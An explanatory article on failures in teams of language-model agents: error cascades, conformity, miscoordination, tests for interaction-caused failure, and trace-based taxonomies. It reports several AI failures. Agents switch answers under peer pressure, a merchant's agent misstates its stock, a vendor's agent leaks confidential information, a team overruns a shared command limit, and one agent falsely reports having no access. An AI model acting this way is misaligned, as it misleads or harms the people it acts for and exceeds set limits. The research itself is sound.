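# Error cascades, conformity and miscoordination in teams of language-model agents

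## How language-model agents are joined into teams

Error cascades, conformity and miscoordination are three kinds of failure in teams of AI agents. The agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. One agent can search the web, write code and edit files, but companies and researchers now often run several together to divide a job, check each other, debate or vote. These teams sometimes fail in ways that one agent working alone does not.

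In an error cascade, other agents accept one agent's mistake and build on it, so the mistake spreads or grows. Conformity means that an agent changes its answer because its peers hold a different one, beyond what their arguments or reliability justify. Miscoordination means that agents' actions conflict, duplicate each other or leave gaps, though each may be sensible on its own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents."

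### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and usually tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their surroundings. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, turns the model's text into actions (a search, a command, an edit to a file) and feeds the results back in.

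On each turn of the loop, the model reads the history so far and picks an action. The environment returns a result, and the software adds the action and the result to the history. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) write this as a = π(h), o = E(a), and new h = h + (a, o), where h is the history, π the model's way of choosing an action, a the action, E the environment and o the result.

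The agent's only information is the history and what the model learned in training. The context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), limits how long the history can be. When the history outgrows the window, the software has to cut or condense it.

A trace is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and result. Kim and colleagues print a very short trace from a Minecraft task in which an agent has to make a diorite wall. The agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. They compare this with a team doing the same kind of job. One agent researches the recipe, which takes no time to look up, and a second checks an inventory that every agent can already see, so only the work of the third agent, which does the crafting, is necessary.

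### What passes between agents, and what gets lost

A team, or multi-agent system, is two or more agents that exchange messages or share a workspace while doing a task. Its topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others.

The simplest way for agents to communicate is by text message, where one agent's output becomes part of another's input. Agents can also communicate through files. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on the same code with no leader and no direct messages. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team in which each agent had its own virtual machine and all of them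 shared a forum and a code repository. In November 2026 Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that worked through a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Whatever the channel, an agent usually passes on a summary that leaves out part of its history. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer-support agent needs information about an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. A second agent reads the order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long, and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that the first one needs. The compression is intended here, but it works only if the summarising agent can tell what the recipient will need. Often it can't, because it has not seen the recipient's side of the job. Kim and colleagues call such communication "lossy", and Anthropic compares repeated handoffs to the telephone game, in which a whispered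 sentence changes a little with each child who passes it along.

### One market report, five arrangements

Suppose a bicycle maker wants a short report on electric cargo bikes in Denmark, with a recommendation on whether to enter the market. Suppose also that a footnote in the official sales table marks the latest year's figure as provisional.

A single agent finds a table of sales figures, reads its footnote, collects competitors' prices, looks up the subsidy rules and writes the report. The footnote is still in the agent's history when it writes, as long as the history fits in the context window. If the agent misreads the table, there is no other agent to notice the mistake.

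In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before it. A researcher gathers notes, an analyst turns the notes into a forecast, and a writer turns the forecast into a report. If the researcher's notes include a growth rate but omit the footnote marking it as provisional, the analyst will treat the rate as settled, and the writer, who sees only the forecast, has even less reason to doubt it. A programmer often fixes the order of the steps in advance. Anthropic's guide calls this a workflow and keeps the word "agent" for models that direct their own steps, but Reid and colleagues observe that error cascades occur in workflows too. The guide suggests putting programmed checks between the steps. A check can easily confirm that the forecast contains a number for each year, but a missing footnote is harder to catch.

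An orchestrator is an agent that hands out subtasks and combines the results. For the cargo-bike report, it might send one worker to study demand, another to study competitors and a third to study regulation. The workers run at the same time and do not see each other's findings. Suppose the third worker learns that the purchase subsidy ends next year. That should change the demand forecast, but the worker making the forecast will learn of it only if the orchestrator sees the connection and passes it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck for this reason, and warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. The orchestrator is also the only agent that sees the full task, so no worker can tell if it has divided the job badly.

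A debating group has no leader. Three agents each write a recommendation, read the other two and answer again, for several rounds or until they agree. The main appeal of debate is that an agent that saw the footnote can tell the others about it. But that agent can also drop the point if the other two are confident.

Finally, there are independent voters. Five agents each do the whole job with no contact, and a few lines of ordinary code count how many recommend entering the market. No agent can mislead another, or help one. (The layout that Kim and colleagues call "independent" differs in one respect: its last step joins the agents' outputs together without taking a vote.)

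Real systems often mix these arrangements. Kim and colleagues include a hybrid in which an orchestrator directs the work but some workers can also write to each other. The number of channels depends on the layout. An orchestrator with ten workers needs ten, while ten debaters who all read one another need 45, one for each pair.

### Why anyone uses a team

The most obvious reason to use a team is parallel work. Several agents can search different parts of a large subject at once, as the three workers did with demand, competitors and regulation. In *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic advises expecting parallel work to improve thoroughness more than speed, because the extra computation often makes the whole run longer.

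A team also allows specialisation. An agent with too many tools, often 20 or more according to Anthropic, has trouble choosing the right one. Some roles also call for conflicting instructions. For example, a support agent should be patient with customers, while a code reviewer should be critical. Splitting the roles gives each agent a short list of tools and instructions suited to one role.

Splitting work among agents also gives each one a separate context. Models can do worse as their histories fill with material irrelevant to the current step, and an agent with its own context starts without that material. This benefit comes with the loss described above, because the same boundary that keeps 2,000 tokens of order history away from the support agent would also keep out the one line that explained the fault. Where the designer draws the boundary therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic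 recommends dividing work by what each agent needs to know. For example, the agent that writes a piece of software should usually write its tests as well.

The last reason to use a team is cross-checking, in which one agent produces a draft and another compares it with stated requirements. The checker needs little background, since it can test a program without knowing how it was written, but it does need specific criteria. Anthropic warns in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will simply approve it.

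Teams cost more to run than single agents because they call the model more often. If a single agent takes ten steps, it calls the model about ten times. Five such agents working separately make about 50 calls, and five debating for three rounds make about 150. In Anthropic's testing, teams typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The company also says it has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams, then find that better instructions for one agent worked as well. Whether a team is worth the extra money depends heavily on the task and the layout.

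### What a vote can promise

The case for cross-checking has a precise form when agents vote. Take the five voters and their two options, enter or stay out. Suppose each picks the right option 60% of the time, and suppose their errors are independent, so that learning that one voter was wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one was. The majority is right if three, four or five voters are right:

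- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five voters are right. The sum is 0.683, the probability that the group is right. A group of 11 equally accurate voters would be right about 75% of the time, and a group of 101 about 98%.

This is the idea behind a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and assumes that voters are competent and independent. Competence means that each voter is more likely than not to be right. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority of five would be right less often than a single voter, at 31.7%.

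Independence is the harder condition to meet. If the five voters always gave the same answer, the majority would be right 60% of the time, no more often than any one of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), writing about democracy, call voter independence "notoriously violated". Voters in a democracy are at least different people, whereas agents that run on the same model may share mistakes before they exchange a word. Designers also give up independence deliberately when they let agents read each other's answers before settling on their own, in the hope that good arguments will prevail. The 68.3% figure no longer applies to such a team, which may do better or worse depending on what makes its agents change their answers.

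### Asch and the unanimous group

People in groups change their minds for reasons other than good arguments. The best-known evidence comes from experiments the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male college students who were shown a line and said aloud, in turn, which of three others matched its length. All but one were working with Asch and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials. The remaining student sat near the end and answered after hearing most of them.

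People matching the lines in ordinary circumstances made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Under pressure from the group, the 123 students Asch tested went along with the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter of them never did, and others did so nearly every time. The result has held up reasonably well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) found an error rate of 33% in Bern, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite an earlier analysis of 44 replications in which the average was 25%.

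Even under pressure from the majority, nearly two thirds of the students' answers were correct. Those who yielded did so for different reasons. When Asch interviewed them, some said they had concluded that they must be wrong, while others said they had gone along to avoid spoiling his results. The first group was treating the majority as evidence, which is often reasonable, so the definition of conformity has to include the words "beyond what their arguments or their reliability justify". In Asch's experiment, the majority offered no arguments, and the wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch.

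Asch also varied the group's size and unanimity. A single opponent had little effect, and students erred 3.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but adding more, up to 15, made little difference. Unanimity mattered much more than numbers, since the students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the correct answer.

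## When a failure belongs to the interaction and not to one agent

Asch could attribute his students' mistakes to the group because he knew how rarely people misjudged the lines alone. Claims that interaction caused a team of agents to fail need the same comparison with agents working alone, and many lack it. When five agents debate a question and settle on a wrong answer, the debate may have misled them, or the model may get that question wrong even without a debate. The trace doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't record how each agent would have answered alone.

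A failure is interaction-emergent if it appears when agents interact and disappears when one comparable agent does the whole job. Four tests help to establish this:

1. **Matched baseline.** One agent with the same model, information, tools and compute succeeds at the job.
2. **Message test.** The failure goes away when the experimenter removes, replaces or delays the messages between agents.
3. **Resampling test.** The failure happens more often than it does when one agent simply tries several times.
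4. **Source test.** The failure happens more often when a text comes from a peer than when the same text comes from a user or from the agent itself.

None of these is enough alone, mainly because single agents are less steady than one might expect. A single agent builds on its own mistakes over a long task, changes its answer when someone merely asks again, and yields to users who contradict it. Any of these behaviors can be mistaken for a team failure.

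### Matching the single agent

A fair single-agent baseline is hard to build. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, compared results for 164 combinations of model and task from TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier have different permissions. Under the default grading, teams passed 35.4% of the time, and a single agent with the same information passed 15.9%. Most of that gap arose because the single agents often didn't write the sign-off that the grader required from a verifier. When Heng counted those runs as passes, the figures were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

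Information is another common mismatch. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, build on a proof by Ao and colleagues. It concerns two designs that differ both in their layout and in what their agents can read. In that situation, the results cannot show which difference mattered. The right match for a team is therefore one agent that has everything the members have between them. (In a hidden-profile task, where single members hold the facts that reveal the right option, this agent marks the ceiling for the group.)

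Compute is even harder to match, because a layout with more agents makes more calls. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five layouts on 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They fixed the model, the tools, the prompt template and the output limit per call, but let total compute vary and reported it. No difference between any pair of layouts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

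A single-agent baseline also has to take as many steps as the team does. Suppose each step of a job has a 2% chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects. The chance of at least one such error is then 18% in a run of 10 steps and 64% in a run of 50, whether one agent takes the steps or five. A researcher who compares a long team run with a short single-agent run will attribute errors to the team that are due to the extra steps.

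When a well-matched single agent succeeds where the team failed, this shows only that something about the team's setup was at fault. The cause may have been the messages between agents, the role instructions, or a context that left out half the task.

### Changing the messages

An experimenter can test whether the messages matter by changing them. In the cargo-bike pipeline, the experimenter can restore the missing footnote, change nothing else and run the analyst again. If the forecast now treats the growth rate as provisional, the warning was lost in the handoff. A bad forecast after deleting the researcher's notes would prove little, because the analyst would have had nothing to work on. In a debate, the experimenter can delay the messages so that each agent commits to an answer before it reads the others. An agent that is already wrong at that point cannot have got the error from its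 peers.

But a message can also fix a failure that poor communication did not cause. Heng gave a model 40 logs in which three teams had repeatedly changed one shared setting, and asked which version was current. With the last event hidden, the model got between 12 and 17 right, depending on how much reasoning it did. Guessing would get about 13. Splitting the job between a planner and a verifier also gave 13, and a majority vote over five samples gave 13 out of 39. Adding one sentence that stated the current version raised the score to 40. A single agent fails at this task because it lacks a necessary fact, though the same failure in a team might look like poor communication.

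The message test can also miss interaction failures. Agents that edit the same file can ruin each other's work without exchanging any messages, so removing messages won't prevent the failure.

### Asking the agent again

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, show how to avoid the easy mistake of counting every changed answer in a debate as persuasion. They gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an academic test, to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies received identical prompts, with the randomness setting at zero, but still disagreed on 1,048 questions. They had follow-up data for 1,040 of these questions, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

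Each agent then answered again in three separate conditions, starting each time from the same first answer. In one condition it reconsidered without seeing anything from its peers. In another it saw their answers, and in the last it saw both their answers and their reasoning. Each agent therefore served as its own control.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers (self-revision) | 1,923 | 37.0% |
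| Held firm alone, but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers (strict conformity) | 960 | 18.5% |
| Switched to a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning too | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues also report a strict conformity rate of 29.3%, or 960 of the 3,277 pairs that stayed stable without peers. This rate can't be added to the 37.0% because the two have different denominators.

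Agents changed their answers 46.9% of the time when they saw their peers' answers and 37.0% of the time in the control, which had no peers, so seeing the answers added about ten percentage points. The control rate also varied widely between models. It was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, so a debate among copies of Qwen3-Plus would include many changes that the debate did not cause.

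The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model changes its answer. On a harder set of 198 science questions, the answers from three identical calls to GPT-4o differed in 22.4% of comparisons. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer and only asked for an answer again, the model changed 8.8% of its answers. With an instruction to reconsider, it changed 16.7%. A fair control therefore has to use the same instruction as the debate.

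The noise affects the conformity figure as well. In the main experiment, each agent answered once per condition, so some of the 960 switches would probably have happened if the agents had answered again without peers. Of those switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. An agent that drops a wrong answer because its peers have a better one may be using evidence sensibly rather than conforming, but "strict conformity" counts both.

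Comparing only overall scores would hide most of this. The agents' majority vote was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both after they had seen each other's reasoning and after they had reconsidered alone. But after they had seen each other's reasoning, the majority was right on 107 questions it had missed when they reconsidered alone, and wrong on another 107 it had answered correctly. Some of those changes are surely noise, but a resampling test based only on totals could miss real harm offset by equal gains.

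### The same words from someone else

An agent that gives up a correct answer after reading a peer's objection might have done so no matter who objected. Language models often give way to users who contradict them, which researchers call sycophancy. To show that peers have a special influence, an experimenter has to give the agent the same objection attributed to a peer, to a user and to the agent's own earlier output, and compare the results.

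The text of a peer's message can strongly influence a model's answer, even when the source stays the same. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o one peer with a wrong answer and varied only the peer's text. The model adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when the peer merely stated it, and 87.0% of the time when the peer added a plausible argument. These rates do not describe ordinary debates, because the questions came from cases where peer reasoning seemed to have misled the model before.

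The source test helps explain why an agent yielded, but it is a poor way to decide whether the team's messages did any harm. If a model gives way to peers and users equally often, peers have no special influence and the failure does not pass the test. In an actual team, though, a peer supplied the false claim, and without it the agent would have kept its correct answer.

### Caused, amplified or revealed

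Interaction causes a failure if the matched single agent doesn't show it. It amplifies a failure if the single agent shows it less often or less severely than the team. If the failure rate is the same for both, interaction only reveals the failure by making it easier to see.

Suppose a single agent omits the footnote from the cargo-bike report in 10% of runs. If a team omits it just as often, and a second agent happens to notice, the team has revealed an existing weakness. If the team omits it in 30% of runs, it has amplified the weakness threefold. Kim and colleagues calculate an error amplification factor in a similar way. If the team omits the footnote but the single agent never does, something about the team is the cause.

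In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, self-revision is a weakness that debate only reveals, while the rise from 37.0% to 46.9% is amplification. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because reorganising a team won't stop a model from changing its answers when it works alone.

### Every agent right, the team wrong

The clearest cases of interaction causing a failure are those in which no agent makes a mistake. Heng gives a simple example in which two agents share a budget of 10 test runs and have used none of it. Each wants 6, sees that 6 is within the budget and goes ahead. Each choice was valid given the budget when the agent started, but together they use 12 runs. More generally, agents that check only their own usage cannot ensure that they stay within a shared limit.

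The same thing can happen with rules. Suppose three agents plan the cargo bike's launch in Denmark. One must schedule advertising for the launch month (A = L). Another must schedule the launch for the same month as the first deliveries (L = D). The third must keep advertising and deliveries in different months because the same small staff handles both (A ≠ D). Any two of these rules are compatible, so checking the agents in pairs will reveal no conflict. But A = L and L = D imply A = D, so no schedule satisfies all three.

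Heng uses a theorem from database theory to say when this can happen. Checks between pairs of agents are enough exactly when the overlaps between the agents' responsibilities form a tree, a network without loops. An orchestrator that holds all the shared facts makes the network a tree, with the workers as branches. Three planners who each share a date with the other two form a loop, so checks between pairs don't guarantee that all three plans are consistent.

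Missing information is a separate problem, and Heng's central theorem covers it. An agent can always choose a valid action if and only if at least one action is valid in every state that would produce what it observes. If k states look the same and no two of them share a valid action, no strategy can guarantee more than a 1 in k chance of being right. In the 40 logs, k was 3. Adding agents doesn't help unless they bring in new information, because messages can only pass on what somebody already knows. The theorem applies equally to an agent working alone, so a failure of this kind is not interaction-emergent.

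In one of Heng's experiments, agents matched equivalent terms across several ontologies, which are structured lists of concepts. As a baseline, a single agent saw all the candidate matches and left no hidden contradictions in 40 tasks. When separate agents each handled one pair of ontologies, 9 of the 40 combined results contained a contradiction, and checking each pair caught none of these contradictions.

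In another experiment, teams with a shared limit of 20 commands used between 57 and 72 in all five runs. A single agent stayed within the limit in all five of its runs. The samples are small, and Heng treats the single agent as a reference point rather than a causal comparison, but the gap is striking.

Showing the team a live count reduced how far it went over its limit, but it still went over in four of five runs. Software that refused the 21st command stopped this completely. The live-count result fits Heng's argument less well than the two-agent example does, because an agent that sees the limit has been reached and still runs another command has arguably made a mistake of its own.

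### The claim that some failures are irreducible

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (originally titled *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*). From simulations of 15 risks, they conclude that interaction produces failures that "cannot be reduced to individual agents". They say they vary features of the interaction, such as who can write to whom, while holding the agents' roles and goals fixed. This is close to the message test, but it doesn't show how a single agent would have done.

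Huang and colleagues tested a medical pipeline in which one agent recommends the treatment that clinical guidelines support, and then another, playing a biased senior clinician, recommends a worse one. When the last two agents were not told that the clinician was senior, the pipeline produced the right plan in all ten runs. When their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, it produced the wrong plan in all ten, even though the instructions also included a warning that authorities may be wrong. The bad recommendation was present both times, so the description made the difference. A single agent given both recommendations and the same description might also have deferred, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

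One scenario does include a single-model baseline, but it doesn't establish that interaction caused the failure. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous request directly, but never did so in repeated trials as the first agent in a travel or trading pipeline. The first agent reads the user's request before any other agent has written anything, so its peers cannot have misled it. Its role is a more likely explanation, since its job was to turn requests into plans or orders. A better baseline would give the same instructions to an agent working alone.

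In other scenarios, it is even less clear that the failure belongs to the interaction. In a news team, seven agents that relied on popular sources outnumbered three that checked specialist ones, and the final verdict accepted a false story in six of ten runs. One agent with the same evidence might have accepted it too. In an advertising pipeline, three agents in turn reworked a product report, and another model scored the final text for inaccuracy on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33, but a single agent asked to write an advertisement may exaggerate just as much. These experiments show that the failures occur in teams, but not that they depend on the interaction between agents.

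### Looking for structure in the group's behaviour

Another approach, used in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), is to test whether a group's behaviour contains information that no single member's behaviour contains. In the main experiment, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the sum has to hit a hidden target. They exchange no messages and learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. Identical strategies work badly. If the target is 305 and all ten agents guess the same number, the closest totals they can reach are 300 and 310, so they have to guess different numbers, such as five guessing 30 and five guessing 31.

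The test uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Information is redundant if several agents each carry it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if it is available only from several agents taken together. Two coin tosses give a simple example of synergy. Neither coin alone tells you whether the two match, but both together do. One of Riedl's measures is

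S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the distance between the group's sum and the target, Xₖ is agent k's guess compared with an equal share of the target, and t is the round. If S is positive, the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the agents' separate guesses do when one adds up their contributions.

Riedl then compares the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, and so destroys any stable roles. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks the coordination between them.

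The pooled results from 600 games with GPT-4.1 showed significant synergy. But only about 3.5% of individual games passed the usual 5% threshold on this measure, no more than one would expect by chance, so the finding depends on pooling. Riedl also gave some groups personas and told them to think about what the other agents might do. This made the agents' behaviour more coordinated but did not significantly raise their success rate.

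Riedl states that the study does not try to show that a team does better than a single agent. A positive score is evidence of structure in the group, which could contribute to failure as well as success. In a follow-up paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of the task. Identical agents acting in lockstep would not qualify, because they all carry the same information.

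Requiring synergy excludes a mistake that all the copies make from the start, which seems right. But it would probably also exclude a false figure that passes from one agent to the next until they all repeat it, because by then the agents' information is redundant. Interaction still spread that error, so synergy is too strict a standard for error cascades.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Matched single agent | Changed messages | Repeated sampling | Same text from another source | Likely verdict |
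|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker repeats a step that another has done | May repeat steps too, especially once old ones drop out of its history | Tell each worker what the others have done, then count again | Count repeats over several solo runs | Give the agent its own note that the step is done | Revealed if solo runs have as many repeats; caused if repeats occur only when workers can't see each other's progress |
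| A writer copies a false figure | May build on its own misreading too | Put the correct figure in the message | Check how often one agent misreads the source | Present the figure as the user's or the writer's own | Usually amplified: one agent makes the error and the handoff spreads it |
| An agent flips its answer in a debate | Let it reconsider alone with the same compute | Hide the peers' answers | Subtract the changes that happen without peers (37.0% for Hao and colleagues) | Have a user raise the same objection | Amplified if peers add to the rate of change; otherwise revealed |
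| Two agents make conflicting edits | Can see its first edit before making the second | Removing messages won't help; show the current file or lock it | Each edit may be fine in every sample | Has no bearing, since nobody persuaded anyone | Caused by the division of work |

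## What failures appear in recorded runs of agent teams

Much of the evidence on how agent teams fail comes not from experiments but from researchers reading recorded runs, or traces, and sorting the failures into a taxonomy. This method can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it gives weaker evidence about causes because most of these studies don't compare the team with a matched single agent.

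### Building a taxonomy from traces

The best-known taxonomy of failures in agent teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read about 150 recorded runs, noted what went wrong in each and grouped similar problems into named failure modes. Three annotators then labelled runs independently, compared their labels and revised the definitions, reducing the list from 18 modes to 14 over several rounds.

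The annotators finished with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of labels on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when a mode is rare. If two annotators each mark a mode as present in a random 10% of traces, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). In that case, a kappa of 0.88 would mean agreeing about 98% of the time.

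Reading traces is slow, so Cemri and colleagues had a language model label all 1,642. Its labels agreed well with the experts' overall (kappa 0.77), though agreement could still be poor on rare failure modes. The traces came from seven team systems working on programming, mathematics and general questions. The agents ran on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the failure frequencies may not hold for current teams.

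MAST has three categories. Going by the definitions, only two of the 14 modes need a second agent:

| Category | Failure modes | Modes that need a second agent |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when the job is done | None |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | Withholding information; ignoring another agent's input |
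| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | None |

In the October 2025 version of the paper, repeating steps accounts for 15.7% of the failures, failing to recognise that the task is complete for 12.4%, and disobeying the task instructions for 11.8%. Earlier versions give different shares. Together these three modes make up about 40% of the failures, and all of them can also occur in an agent working alone.

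### The same labels on a lone agent

Researchers at Berkeley and IBM have since applied MAST to what appears to be a single agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) posted the first results in December 2025, and Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, gave a fuller account two months later. They labelled 310 traces from ITBench, a test in which an agent has to find the cause of faults in a company's computer systems. They describe the traces as the work of "an SRE agent built with Codex". (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the job of keeping such systems running, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.)

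At least eight of the 14 failure modes in MAST appeared in runs of a single agent. In one of these modes, the agent acts against its own reasoning by describing a sensible next step and then doing something else. This happened in 92% of the failed runs with Kimi-K2 and 94% of those with GPT-OSS-120B. The mode belongs to MAST's category of misalignment between agents, but that name is misleading because the failure also occurs when an agent works alone.

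Some failure modes are unreliable signs of failure. Step repetition appeared in more than 90% of the runs in which Kimi-K2 succeeded, because engineers often check a reading again to see whether a repair has worked. Cemri and colleagues also found their failure modes in successful team runs. Incorrect verification was a better warning sign. For Gemini 3 Flash, Sebin and colleagues report a 52% increase in this mode in failed runs compared with successful ones.

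Interaction might still do harm by amplifying such weaknesses in a team. We can't determine from MAST's shares whether this happens, because neither study ran a team and a single agent on the same tasks. The shares measure only how the labelled failures of certain older teams divide into 14 types.

Another way to test a diagnosis is to fix the supposed cause. Cemri and colleagues tried this on ChatDev, a team of agents that play the staff of a software company. The original team succeeded on 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Better prompts raised this to 34.4%, and a new topology raised it to 40.6%. These gains amount to three and five more tasks than the original team completed, which could be due to chance. Better prompts might also have helped a single agent just as much. Sebin and colleagues mention improvements of up to 53% from larger changes, such as adding an agent that reminds the others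 of the state of the job.

### Agents that serve different people

In many planned uses of agents, the members of a group act for different people or organisations. A buyer's agent may negotiate with a seller's, or a law firm's agent may ask a client's agent for documents. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with such groups in 488 scenarios, which included legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. They use the term "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent acts for.

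Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated computing environment with private files and tools, and could communicate with the others only by message. The models were much newer than those in MAST and included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

Software tagged events in the traces, such as an agent filing its work before a peer had replied. The researchers then grouped the behaviour they saw until the categories stopped changing. They checked the important labels against the record of what each agent had done, because an agent may claim that it cannot open a file it never tried to open. The resulting taxonomy, A2-Failures, has 20 failure modes in four categories: finding peers and giving them work, keeping facts and records consistent, checking claims, and acting in the principal's interest.

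Many lead agents didn't ask for what they needed. In one legal task, the lead's memo listed an expert's report as "not provided", but the lead had never contacted the colleague who had it. Leads were much more likely to contact a colleague if their instructions named the documents that colleague had. Leads also often filed their work before a colleague had replied, more so in larger teams.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked a peer's factual claim against a source. In one task, the team had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup, and only one of the lead agent's teammates could reach the web. When the sandbox blocked its built-in browsing tool, that agent told the others it had no usable access, and the team scored zero. In another run, an agent in the same position fetched the answer with a command-line tool.

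This finding is narrow, because agents did compare claims with evidence they already held, and some reran calculations. In a shopping task, one agent wanted eight tents, and the merchant's agent said that only two were available and the rest would have to wait for a restock in 18 days. The shopper pointed out that a public dispatch list contradicted this and asked for the true stock. The merchant's agent refused to say, and the shopper gave up, although the merchant had 40 tents.

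The experiment's design also limited what agents could check. Many documents were in another agent's private container, so an agent could ask about them again but could not read them itself. It would help to know how often agents skipped checks they could have made.

The study also doesn't show that agents trust peers more than other sources. Lone agents skip checks too, and Shekkizhar and colleagues match this mode to one in MAST, but they list seven of their 20 modes as having no counterpart there. One of the seven is the mistake from the World Cup task, in which an agent wrongly concludes that it lacks a capability. An agent working alone in a sandbox could make that mistake too. Others, such as two parties filing contradictory records, clearly need at least two agents.

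Scores for the final result missed many of these failures. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides recorded a settlement of $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome, although the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information. In 73 of 175 valid agreements from contract negotiations, both sides recorded the same terms but missed available joint gains.

Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that their claims concern which failures occur, not how often. For example, they ran all the Anthropic models in Claude Code, so they can't fully separate the effect of a model from the effect of the software around it.

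### Debates that end with the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of failures in teams that mainly deliberate. The teams, typically of three, five or seven agents, answered questions or wrote code, read each other's answers and tried again, usually for at most five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of those that went beyond one round. The agents ran on open-weight models ranging in size from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind today's best.

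A language model summarised each failed run and suggested labels for it. Software merged near-duplicate labels, and the researchers and other models sorted the remaining labels into six categories. A run could have several labels. To check the taxonomy, people described what had gone wrong in a sample of runs without seeing it. Of the errors they identified, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

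Pitre and colleagues found recovery failures in 94.9% of the failed runs and consensus failures in 83.4%. In a recovery failure, the group did not correct an error or did not keep a correction. In a consensus failure, it settled on an answer in a flawed way, for example by agreeing before anyone had checked. Communication failures in the narrow sense, such as not sharing information, appeared in only 14%.

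The 94.9% is less informative than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates tells us more:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Any recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Any consensus failure | 51% | 93% |
| Any coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
| Any reasoning failure | 35% | 35% |
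| Any failure with tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |

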